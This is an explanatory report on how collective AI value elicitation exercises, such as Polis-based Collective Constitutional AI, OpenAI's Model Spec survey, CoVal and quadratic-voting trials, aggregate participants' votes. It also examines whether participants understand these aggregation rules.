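# When Participants Misunderstand the Rules of Collective AI Value Elicitation

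## What these exercises ask of participants, and what there is to understand

In a value elicitation exercise, organisers ask a group of people how an AI model should behave. Participants may vote on short statements, rank a chatbot's candidate replies, or discuss a question and agree on recommendations. The organisers then combine the answers into one collective result, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. People can take part without understanding how that rule works. This can spoil the result or make no difference, so anyone who runs or judges an exercise needs to know which is the case.

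### One participant's session

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nongovernmental organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The wording comes from Anthropic's own account of the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*. A research paper on the exercise with the same title (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes what a participant saw.

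Before she could take part, she answered two screening questions, one about what she had recently read in the news and one about what she had discussed with friends and family. Only people who ticked generative AI both times received an invitation, because participants in pilots without this filter had written confused and off-topic text. She then read on the web page that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and that the AI researchers running it wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values.

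The participant then saw a statement, such as "The AI should be obedient to the user", with three options: "Agree", "Disagree" and "Pass / Unsure". When she chose one, another statement appeared. After 30 votes she could write a statement for others to vote on. The average participant cast 34 votes, only four more than the minimum needed to write one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation.

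The software behind the page was a modified version of Polis, an open-source tool for collecting opinions from large groups. In a Polis deployment, which can be about any topic, the organiser posts an opening question, adds a few seed statements as examples and invites people in. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the tool's makers, describes a 2015 deployment in Taiwan on the regulation of Uber, in which close to 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them wrote statements. Across all deployments, there are roughly ten voters for every person who writes a statement, according to the *FAQ* of the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. Most participants therefore use only the three buttons.

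Much of the process happens out of participants' sight. Polis stores an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. When Small and colleagues wrote, participants could not mark a statement as important to them. The software sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups, and the 2023 exercise had two. Polis also gives each statement a group-aware consensus score by multiplying together the estimated shares of each opinion group that agree with it. Huang and colleagues built their list of rules from the statements with the highest scores.

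### Who runs these exercises, and why interest continued

The Collective Intelligence Project calls its exercises alignment assemblies. Its founders explain in the project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* that they chose the name because the exercises aim to align technology with collective values and bring ordinary people together, online and in person. The term does not refer to a particular method. The 2023 pilots described in the project's *Alignment Assemblies* include one with OpenAI that produced a ranked list of the AI risks that most worried the American public, one with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs on how government should respond to generative AI, and one with Creative Commons on the use of openly licensed work in AI training. The organisation took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can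 alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*.

An alignment assembly can produce a collectively drafted constitution. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called the constitution. Anthropic's employees had curated the existing constitution, but in 2023 the company trained a research model on one derived from the public's votes.

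OpenAI has since run its own exercise, without Polis. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four candidate replies to each. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants also rated written criteria for a good reply, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published those ratings as a dataset in *CoVal*.

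In 2026 the question of who should control AI became more pressing. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, objects that Claude's constitution leaves Anthropic to decide, and that so thorough a document closes off matters the public should still be arguing about. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that development of the most capable models needed pacing. In response, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed that a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, set that pace. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is a fellow of the Collective Intelligence Project, so the people who advocate these exercises overlap with those who run them. Introducing an interview with Tang a few weeks later, Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI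 Governance*, noted that demand for AI regulation had surged but that polls indicated only broadly what kind people would accept. That same autumn, a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI was designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

Researchers are also trying formats that would give participants more to understand. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested three ways for 746 people to divide an AI safety budget. In one, people briefed an AI agent that then argued on their behalf. Most people preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. In separate simulations, an agent moved the group's budget further towards the wishes of the person it represented when that person had told it to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Participants who don't know this lose influence to those who do.

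### Task, rule and use

Task comprehension means knowing what one is asked to do and what each button or mark means. Hitzig and colleagues asked participants to rate each criterion from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether the model should do what the criterion described or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. A participant who misread the scale as running from "unimportant" to "important" might enter −10 for a criterion he did not care about, and the dataset would record the strongest possible demand that the model avoid it.

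Rule comprehension means knowing how the answers are combined and what one's own answer can change. On Polis, by the definition in Small and colleagues, a pass counts among the votes on a statement. If 8 of 10 voters in an opinion group have agreed and an eleventh passes, the share who agree drops from 80 to 73 percent, just as it would if the eleventh had pressed "Disagree". A participant who knows what the pass button is for could still easily assume that passing is an abstention that leaves the statement's score unchanged.

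Use comprehension means knowing what the organisers will do with the collective result. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, staff and a reasoning model drafted proposals from the rankings, and internal reviewers weighed these against safety policy and product plans. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. A participant could have understood the task and the rule and still mistaken the exercise for a binding vote. Such a mistake may affect how much effort she puts in, or whether she later feels cheated.

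### Four things that look like misunderstanding

Inattention is the problem most likely to be mistaken for misunderstanding. An inattentive participant understands what the buttons do but has not read the sentence in front of her. When Hitzig and colleagues asked for written criteria, some people typed "Yes", "+1" or "I like this", and the researchers removed these entries as failures to follow instructions. Some of those people may not have understood what a criterion was, while others may have wanted to get to the next page.

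A participant who has no opinion and passes has made no error, but even specialists interpret a pass in several ways. Huang and colleagues read it as "neutrality or indecision". Polis reports have a section listing every statement on which more than 30 percent of viewers passed, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty* explains, and the section's heading suggests ignorance or doubt. In *An icon for "pass"?*, an online discussion among people who develop and use Polis, one developer defends the button as a deliberate catch-all, and another contributor worries that too specific an icon could lead people to expect the statement to come back later.

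A strategic voter misstates her opinion because she expects a better result from doing so. Huang and colleagues kept the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, so a participant who knew of the limit had some reason to vote against a statement she mildly liked to leave room for one she liked more. Voting this way requires a belief about the rule. That belief is often correct, but it can also be false, and then the vote is both strategic and mistaken.

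Finally, some people understand the rule and dislike it. Because group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' shares of agreement, a small opinion group can give a low score to a statement that most participants support. This protects minorities, as its designers intended, but a participant may reasonably think it unfair to the majority. The organisers have to answer that as an objection to the design, because explaining the rule again will not help.

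### What a single "disagree" can mean

One of the 21 seed statements in the 2023 exercise was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Eight participants could press "Disagree", each for a different reason.

| What the participant is thinking | What lies behind the vote |
|---|---|
| "A novelist may need a bigoted character. The AI should be able to write one." | A real objection, correctly expressed |
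| "Racist and sexist things? I'm against those." | Task misunderstanding: he judged the topic and overlooked the "not" |
| "Good idea, sloppy wording. It has a majority anyway, so my vote can't hurt it." | Rule misunderstanding: no majority line exists, and every vote moves the score |
| "So the government will ban people from saying these things online." | Use misunderstanding: the result trains a chatbot |
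| "Twenty-eight done, two to go, then I can write my own." | Inattention |
| "No idea, but passing feels like shirking." | No opinion |
| "I'd like this one, but I want the places for statements I care about more." | Strategic voting |
| "This scoring is rigged. No to everything." | Disagreement with the rule |

Polis records a −1 for each of the eight people. An analyst who has only the vote cannot tell which of them cast it, and each vote lowers the score by the same amount.

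A participant's other votes help a little. Other people submitted "AI should not encourage racism", and someone who agreed with that statement but disagreed with the seed statement probably made a mistake. But the analyst still has to guess whether the participant misread a statement or barely read it, and someone who carefully distinguished between saying and encouraging would cast the same two votes. A long run of disagree votes might come from a protester, a bored participant or a committed libertarian, and somebody has to ask the participant to find out which.

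### How often, and with what effect

Anyone who relies on such a result needs to know how often participants misunderstand the procedure and how much those misunderstandings change the result.

Organisers can estimate how often participants misunderstand the procedure by using a comprehension check, a question with a right answer, such as "Does a pass affect a statement's score?" Asking participants whether the procedure was clear is easier but gives weaker evidence, since someone who mistakes a pass for an abstention has no reason to feel confused. In elections, misunderstanding can also show up as ballot errors, which are marks that break the voting instructions. In ranked-choice voting, where voters rank candidates and votes for eliminated candidates move to the next choice, officials can count ballots that give two candidates the same rank. Polis has no equivalent error to count because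 every button on the screen is a valid choice. Researchers have also run experiments on less familiar methods, including quadratic voting, in which n votes for one option cost n squared credits from a fixed budget, so three votes cost nine.

Not knowing how votes are scored changes the result only if it changes how somebody votes, so even widespread ignorance may cause no distortion. Suppose none of 1,000 Polis participants has heard of opinion groups, but all of them read each statement and press the button that matches their view. All 1,000 would fail a comprehension check on the scoring, but they would cast the same votes as 1,000 experts who held the same views and answered honestly, and the exercise would produce the same list of rules.

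The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. Random errors, which favour no option or group, tend to blur the differences between popular and unpopular statements, but in a large exercise the statements often keep their order. Directional errors, which push the result one way or are concentrated in one group, can change the result even when they are few. For example, if one opinion group has 90 percent of the participants and another has 10 percent, a statement that 90 percent of each group supports has a group-aware consensus of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is well above the 0.723 that a statement effectively needed in the 2023 exercise. But if a fifth of the supporters in the smaller group, fewer than 2 percent of all participants, overlook a "not" and press "Disagree", agreement in that group falls to 72 percent, the score falls to about 0.65, and the statement drops out of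 the constitution.

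## How votes become model behavior in the main exercises

The calculation above covers one step of the 2023 exercise. To know what her vote could change, a participant also needed to know which statements the researchers threw out, how the software assigned people to opinion groups, and how researchers edited the winning statements before training. In OpenAI's later exercises, staff decided more of what happened after people had answered.

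### Sorting the statements and the people

The 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the submitted statements from 1,127 to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Judging relevance took some knowledge of how training works. For example, Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution could not give the model a way to report anything. They reworded other statements to keep them, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". Anthropic also removed invalid participants from the data before the analysis.

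The researchers then sorted participants into opinion groups with Polis's standard method, which Small and colleagues describe:

1. Polis makes a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Most cells are empty, since participants vote on only a fraction of the statements. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement.
2. It drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
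3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. Participants who voted alike end up close together.
4. It divides the map by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best-separated ones.

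The seven-vote minimum can matter a lot. In the Taiwanese exercise on Uber, only 1,238 of the nearly 2,000 participants remained after the organisers moderated the statements and removed people below the minimum. Analysts can change this minimum. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" and says it is sometimes set higher than seven. The map also leaves out most of the detail in people's votes. In the Uber exercise, its two dimensions captured about 28 percent of the variation. A participant cannot choose her group, and later votes by her or others can move her into a different one.

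### Scoring a statement

For each opinion group, Polis estimates the share of voters who agree with a statement:

share = (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the shares for all the groups:

group-aware consensus = share in group A × share in group B × …

If 90 percent of one group and 85 percent of the other agree with a statement, its score before smoothing is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. That was enough in 2023, when the effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 85 percent support in both groups would have just missed it, at 0.7225. Even if everyone in one group supported a statement, it still needed support from 72.3 percent of the other.

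The 1 and the 2 in the first formula smooth the share of agree votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the score, explains that they set the share at one half when nobody in a group has voted and make the estimate more stable when few people have. Nine agree votes out of ten count as 0.83, while 90 out of 100 count as 0.89.

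Although a pass counts like a disagree vote in this formula, Polis places it midway between agreeing and disagreeing when it draws the map. Passing also affects how many other people see the statement. Polis shows statements in a semi-random order that favours those with many agree votes, few passes, few votes of any kind so far, or a strong tendency to separate people on the map. For a statement with 15 agree votes, 5 disagree votes and no passes, the priority formula in Small and colleagues gives a priority about 9 percent lower if the next participant passes than if she disagrees, leaving aside any change in the map. So someone who passes to stay neutral makes the statement slightly less likely to be shown to others than if she had disagreed.

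The number of groups also changes the score. A statement with 90 percent support in every group scores 0.81 if Polis finds two groups and 0.59 if it finds five. This doesn't distort the ranking within one exercise, because every statement is scored across the same groups, but an organiser who copied the 0.723 cut-off into an exercise with five groups would apply a much stricter standard. The Computational Democracy Project expects options with 70 to 80 percent support across all groups to score highly, but in 2023 a statement with 80 percent support in both groups would have scored 0.64, below the cut-off.

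A single vote counts for more in a small group. Suppose a statement has 140 votes, about the average for the 275 statements in 2023. In the larger group, 90 of 100 voters agree, and in the smaller group, 34 of 40 agree. With smoothing, the score is 91/102 × 35/42 = 0.743. If one supporter in the larger group disagreed or passed instead, the score would fall to 0.735 and the statement would still qualify. The same change in the smaller group would lower the score to 0.722, just below the cut-off.

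This happens because the formula ignores how large the groups are, which *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) calls "peculiar". In the paper's example, one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 people agree in total. If 60 percent of each group agree, the score is 0.36. If 30 people from each group agree, the score rises to 0.43, although support in the larger group has fallen to 43 percent. Remesh, another online deliberation platform, uses the lowest share in any group as the score, which would give 0.60 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. Under that rule, adding a supporter to the group that already agrees more does not change the score.

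Blair and colleagues object mainly to Polis's reliance on a single division of the participants. To score a statement, their alternative divides participants by whether they approve of each of the other statements, scores the statement across each division, and averages the results. In their experiments, this average was much more stable than the Polis score when votes were missing. It might be harder to explain to participants, since each statement's score would depend on the votes on every other statement.

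### From scores to a trained model

Scores in 2023 ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements qualified. The cutoff came from a limit of 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers matched that number because they were using the training method unchanged and thought it more likely to work on a constitution of similar length. Two people separately split the statements into ideas and then settled their differences. Anthropic describes the qualifying statements as the ones that "passed a threshold of consensus within both groups", which a reader could easily take to mean that the researchers first decided how much agreement was enough.

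Three people then merged overlapping statements so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted it. For example, they combined "AI should never control humans" with two others about ruling and leading. This left 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists alongside the company's own 58.

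The researchers also had to turn each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording can weaken a rule. For example, participants voted on "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity", but under the constitution's version, the grader model chooses the response less likely to provide information without that confidence. When both responses are overconfident, the grader still picks one.

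Huang and colleagues used a cut-off to choose which statements to include and ignored the scores after that, so a statement with a score of 0.96 had no more influence than one with 0.73. They mention that they could instead have kept all the statements and used the scores as weights during training. They also left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

To see what the public's principles changed, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics. These tests do not measure whether a model follows its principles, and the evidence on that comes from individual examples. One of the public's principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very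 scary story about death, the other model began one, but the public's model declined, which someone who had voted for a friendly chatbot might not have expected.

The scoring rule matters beyond the 2023 exercise because the Collective Intelligence Project has since built it into a framework, described in its *Community Models*, that lets any community write a constitution for a model.

### Choosing between pairs

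Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poorly suited to ranking options by priority, and they name All Our Ideas as a stronger tool for this. Both are wiki surveys, in which participants can add items for others to judge, but in All Our Ideas participants see two statements at a time and choose the one they prefer. The Collective Intelligence Project used All Our Ideas in June 2023 for its assembly with OpenAI on AI risks.

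*AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the tool, reports that over two weeks 1,000 Americans compared statements about what they wanted to ensure in keeping AI safe for the public. After moderation, the pool contained 136 statements. Participants wrote 44 of them, including the top five.

All Our Ideas gives each statement a score from 0 to 100, an estimate of the chance that it would beat another statement picked at random. The simplest estimate is the win rate, so a statement that wins 60 of its 80 pairings gets 75. A pool of 136 statements contains 9,180 possible pairs, and each participant sees only a small fraction of them.

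This score is purely relative. Suppose every participant approves of three statements, and everyone prefers A to B and B to C. A wins all its pairings, B wins half and C wins none, while on Polis all three would score close to 1. A statement that everybody supports can therefore score 0 on All Our Ideas, and one that people merely dislike less than the others can score high. The tool also has no opinion groups, so a majority with shared priorities can fill the top of the list.

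No formula connected the ranking to a model's behavior. Six participants discussed the results with OpenAI at a roundtable, and the company said it had considered the findings in its broader work on public input.

### Rankings and staff judgment at OpenAI

For its 2025 survey, OpenAI used language models to write four replies to each prompt, three of which were meant to cover different opinions about the best answer. Participants ranked the replies and explained their choices, but they did not read the Model Spec.

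OpenAI then built a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, to compare people's rankings with the Spec. The model reads the Spec and ranks the same four replies according to it. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the rankings and explanations and drafted changes. The ranker then ranked the replies again under each draft, and OpenAI selected drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or did not address them.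 The researcher caught some points that the automated version missed, including one about indirect suicidal intent, but this approach would be hard to use with many more participants.

Both versions depend on judgments that participants could not see. The ranker's reading of the Spec, and therefore the list of disagreements, can change depending on the underlying model. OpenAI says that inferring a general rule from rankings of replies to particular prompts is "not an exact science", and it did not check its final proposals with participants. Its reviewers also considered risks outside the survey, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. Changes at higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, which has OpenAI's own platform-level rules at the top, were less likely to succeed.

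A participant could not have calculated the weight of her ranking, because no formula links a ranking to a change in the Spec.

### Rating criteria in CoVal

The CoVal dataset comes from the same exercise and does use formulas. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these. Language models filtered out unusable entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues then combined the ratings in two versions.

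CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, even those that conflict. When a reply satisfies a criterion, it gains or loses this amount:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

The researchers add up the contributions and divide by the highest total a reply could achieve. A criterion's weight is the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This weight grows slowly, so a criterion written by a single participant has a surprising amount of influence. Suppose 16 people rate a ready-made criterion and their average is 5. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A participant who writes her own criterion and rates it 10 also contributes 10 × 1 = 10. If she had instead raised her rating of the ready-made criterion from 0 to 10, she would have added only 1.25. Before the final division, writing a criterion gave her eight times as much influence as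 rating one, provided that her text passed the filtering.

CoVal-core is a shorter version. Language models, with some human review, reworded the criteria so that each described something desirable, merged those that overlapped, and kept up to four that had high ratings and did not conflict. For a prompt about universal basic income, participants had given a negative rating to a reply that "hints that those less-well off are lazy". In CoVal-core, this became an instruction not to imply it. A reply's score is the share of these criteria that it satisfies, so how strongly participants felt about a criterion affects whether it is selected but not how much it counts toward the score.

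CoVal-full and CoVal-core predicted people's rankings about equally well in a follow-up study, in which 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. The researchers built a crowd ranking from each reply's average position. CoVal-full put pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd 75 percent of the time, and CoVal-core 76 percent. Both matched an individual's preference between two replies less often, a little over 60 percent of the time. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores mainly as a diagnostic and research tool. They used the scores to compare five versions of GPT-5 and did not train a model on them.

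### Paying for strong votes

Nothing in CoVal stops a participant from rating every criterion 10 or −10. Quadratic voting, which none of these exercises used, puts a price on strong votes. All participants get the same budget of credits, and the cost of votes for or against an option rises with the square of their number:

| Votes on one option | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
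| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

With 100 credits, a participant can cast 10 votes on one option or 5 on each of four, for a total of 20. The organisers subtract the votes against each option from the votes for it and compare the net totals.

The rising price of votes is meant to show how much people care. Each extra vote costs about two credits more than the one before, so someone who cares twice as much about an option has reason to buy roughly twice as many votes. A small group with strong views can then beat a larger group with weak ones. Suppose two people spend 81 credits each to support a rule for a chatbot, and fifteen people spend one credit each to oppose it. The rule passes by 18 votes to 15, whereas in an ordinary vote it would lose 15 to 2.

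To use the method well, a participant has to distinguish credits from votes. Someone who thinks 81 credits buy 81 votes will expect nine times the influence she gets, and may spend her whole budget on one or two options when she would have preferred to spread it.

### When comparisons go straight into training

Most human input reaches a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Huang and colleagues used this kind of feedback to make both of their models helpful, so other people's comparisons partly shaped even the model with the public's constitution.

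The standard way to fit a reward model assumes that each reply a has one underlying score, u(a), and that annotators prefer a to b with this probability:

P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) ÷ (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

People disagree, however, and the model is trained without information about who made which comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" and prove that, when it is present, standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. The name comes from an election method in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below. Annotators choosing the better of two replies have no reason to think their choices are counted this way.

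The Borda count can reject the majority's favourite. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank a direct answer first, a balanced one second and a refusal third, while the other 40 percent rank the balanced answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer third. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the balanced answer wins with an average of 1.4 points, against 1.2 for the direct answer.

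| Reply | Beats direct | Beats balanced | Beats refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the direct answer to either alternative, but the balanced answer has the highest average, so the reward model will favour it. This outcome depends on including the refusal, which almost nobody would defend as the best reply. Without it, the direct answer would win 60 to 40.

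This gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If a little over a third of the majority claimed to prefer the refusal to the balanced answer, the balanced answer's average would fall below 60 percent and the direct answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive as a weakness of the training method.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but a few badly need the information. Users would be better off on average if the chatbot mentioned the grant, but the comparisons only show that most people prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using comparisons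 alone can always recover the average benefit. The Borda count sometimes ranks replies in the same order as their average benefit, for instance when people's disagreements amount to random noise that follows the same pattern for every reply.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. In practice, developers have finite data and can choose which replies to compare, and that choice can reverse the result. In the example above, suppose annotators never compare the direct answer with the refusal. The reward model is then fitted to only two results: the direct answer beats the balanced one 60 percent of the time, and the balanced answer always beats the refusal. It will score the direct answer highest, although no annotator has changed her mind. Standard training can therefore act like a Borda count, but it may not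 always do so.

The developer can also change the rule after the annotators have finished. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1 percent of cases. They then used the same answers to train a model that estimated a range of possible scores for each reply, and compared replies by the bottom of that range. The figure fell to 13.4 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness dropped only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

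Two of the other exercises use methods close to the Borda count without naming it. All Our Ideas scores a statement by its chance of beating a random alternative, which is equivalent to its Borda score. The crowd ranking in the CoVal follow-up ordered replies by the average position participants gave them, which produces the Borda order when everyone ranks the same replies.

### The rules side by side

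| Exercise | Aggregation rule | Later human decisions | Influence of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Group-aware consensus; top statements until 95 ideas | Splitting statements into ideas, merging them, rewording them as principles | Switching to "agree" raises one group's share by 1 ÷ (votes in that group + 2), times the other group's share; more in a smaller group |
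| All Our Ideas assembly with OpenAI, 2023 | Estimated chance of beating a random other statement | OpenAI decided what to do with the ranking | One win for one statement and one loss for another; with 80 pairings, about 1 point out of 100 for each |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | No fixed formula; large disagreements with the Model Spec Ranker prompt proposals | Drafting and revising proposals, then adopting, deferring or rejecting them | Cannot be calculated |
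| CoVal-full | Average rating × fourth root of the number of raters, summed over the criteria a reply satisfies | Choice of filters and of the formula | Small for a ready-made criterion; up to eight times larger for one's own, in the example with 16 raters |
| CoVal-core | Share of up to four selected criteria that a reply satisfies | Review of the language models' rewording, merging and selection | Matters only if it changes which criteria make the list |
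| Standard preference training | Borda count, if the theorem's conditions hold | Choice of replies to compare and of the method for fitting the reward model | One comparison among all those in the dataset; depends on which pairs annotators see |

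## What AI exercises show about participants' understanding

Collective Constitutional AI reports no question that tested whether its 1,002 participants understood the scoring, so nobody can say how many misunderstood it. The same is true of two trials of quadratic voting on AI questions and a recent analysis of 119 Polis conversations. The indirect evidence from these exercises includes confused text from pilot participants, ratings of fairness, and questions from Polis users who were puzzled by its output. Most of this evidence concerns whether people understood the task or knew what would happen to the result, and only a little concerns the scoring rule.

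### Collective Constitutional AI

The web page for the 2023 exercise had instructions, collapsible boxes with frequently asked questions, and a contact form. Huang and colleagues say the instructions covered who was running the exercise, what the result was for and what participants should contribute. Their description doesn't mention opinion groups or scores. If one of the collapsible boxes explained these, only participants who opened it would have seen the explanation.

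The clearest signs of confusion came from the pilots. Without seed statements, participants "were often confused and proposed out-of-scope statements", although the paper doesn't report how many. The researchers responded by adding the 21 examples. They also let people write in the form "The AI should not do X", which participants found clearer than the "Choose the response that…" form the training method required.

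These pilot participants had trouble with the task because they didn't know what kind of sentence to write. Their confusion doesn't show whether they understood the rules, since a person can write a suitable statement without having heard of opinion groups, or know the scoring formula and still propose something outside the exercise's scope.

The researchers tried other ways of teaching pilot participants about generative AI before deciding to screen out people unfamiliar with it. They assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people passed the screening only if they had both read about and discussed generative AI recently, which is a stricter test. It probably removed many of the people most likely to misunderstand what a chatbot's rules can do, so the exercise can't show how well the general public would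 have coped. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching about what these systems can and can't do. That would improve use comprehension, but participants would still need a separate explanation of the scoring.

Moderators removed 852 of the 1,127 submitted statements, about three-quarters. That share doesn't show how many participants misunderstood the exercise, because many of the removed statements were duplicates, which a participant could submit without misunderstanding anything, and the paper gives no count for each reason. Moderators removed one statement, "The AI should be up to date with all current events", as out of scope. A constitution can't supply a model with news, so whoever wrote the statement had a mistaken idea of how the organisers could use it. Few people outside an AI company would have known this, and the same person's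 votes on other statements may have been sound.

Pass votes might have revealed more, but Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on. They published the data so that others could. They calculated how evenly each statement split the voters, from 0 to 1, then multiplied the result by the share of votes that were not passes. This lowered the median only from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that passes made up a small share of the votes on most statements. An unusually high number of passes could point to a badly worded statement, but it could not show whether the people who passed knew that they were lowering its score.

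No one reported a bad experience through the contact form. This is only mildly reassuring, because a participant with a false belief about the scoring would not have noticed anything wrong.

### Two trials of quadratic voting

Inclusive.AI is a web platform where people discuss a problem in an AI model, first with a chatbot and then with each other, and vote on how to change the model. Its design borrows from decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups whose members vote with tokens. Tanusree Sharma and her colleagues tested the platform in two trials with the same basic design. The software randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups, one for each combination of two voting methods and two ways of distributing tokens. About half the participants used quadratic voting, in which 4 tokens spent on an option count as 2 votes, and the others used a simpler method. Everyone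 had the same number of tokens in two of the groups, while a fifth of the participants held 80 percent of the tokens in the other two.

Under the unequal distribution, each favoured participant had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. In quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so a favoured participant could cast 4 times as many votes on any one option. To judge whether the vote was fair, participants needed to know both how the tokens were distributed and how they turned into votes.

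*Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, reports on a trial with 183 participants, including people with visual impairments and people from the Global South. Participants discussed a picture that OpenAI's image generator had produced for the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", then voted on four ways of dealing with stereotypes. The voting page described the voting method, and anyone could ask an AI agent to explain it. The paper doesn't report how many people asked or whether they understood the method better afterwards.

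Participants who used quadratic voting rated their method 0.39 points fairer on a five-point scale (p = 0.037). They rated some other aspects of the process lower, including participatory democracy (by 0.22 points) and civil liberties (by 0.20). The survey produced 23 ratings for each comparison, so chance alone should produce about one difference with a p-value below 0.05. Some reported results are also hard to interpret. For example, the paper states that quadratic voters found the process better at maintaining order, but the coefficient beside this claim is negative.

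Even a large and certain difference in perceived fairness would not show that people understood the rule, because someone who mistakenly believes that 4 tokens count as 4 votes can still find quadratic voting fair.

*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes the other trial, which had 114 American participants, all of whom already used generative AI. In a pilot, people had struggled to start a group discussion until the researchers suggested topics, much as Anthropic's pilot participants had needed example statements. In the main trial, participants watched a two-minute video about the task and the app. They then saw a clip from a 2020 presidential debate with GPT-4's interpretation of it, and voted on how to improve such interpretations. Options included providing more specific facts and analysing the speakers' emotions.

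Average satisfaction was similar in all four groups, from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5. Quadratic voters with unequal tokens had the highest average. Perhaps they knew about the inequality and trusted the square root to reduce it, or they hadn't noticed it.

Quadratic voters were also less worried that the distribution of voting power would lead to unexpected outcomes. The paper's coefficients imply a sizeable difference of about one point on the five-point scale when everyone had equal tokens, and almost none when they did not. But people can feel confident about an outcome without knowing how the organisers will calculate it.

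#### Did the surveys test understanding?

According to the survey questions in the appendix to the American trial, participants rated 31 statements about the vote and how democratic it was, and answered four open questions. None of these tested comprehension. Participants were not asked how many votes a given number of tokens would buy, or even whether the method had been clear.

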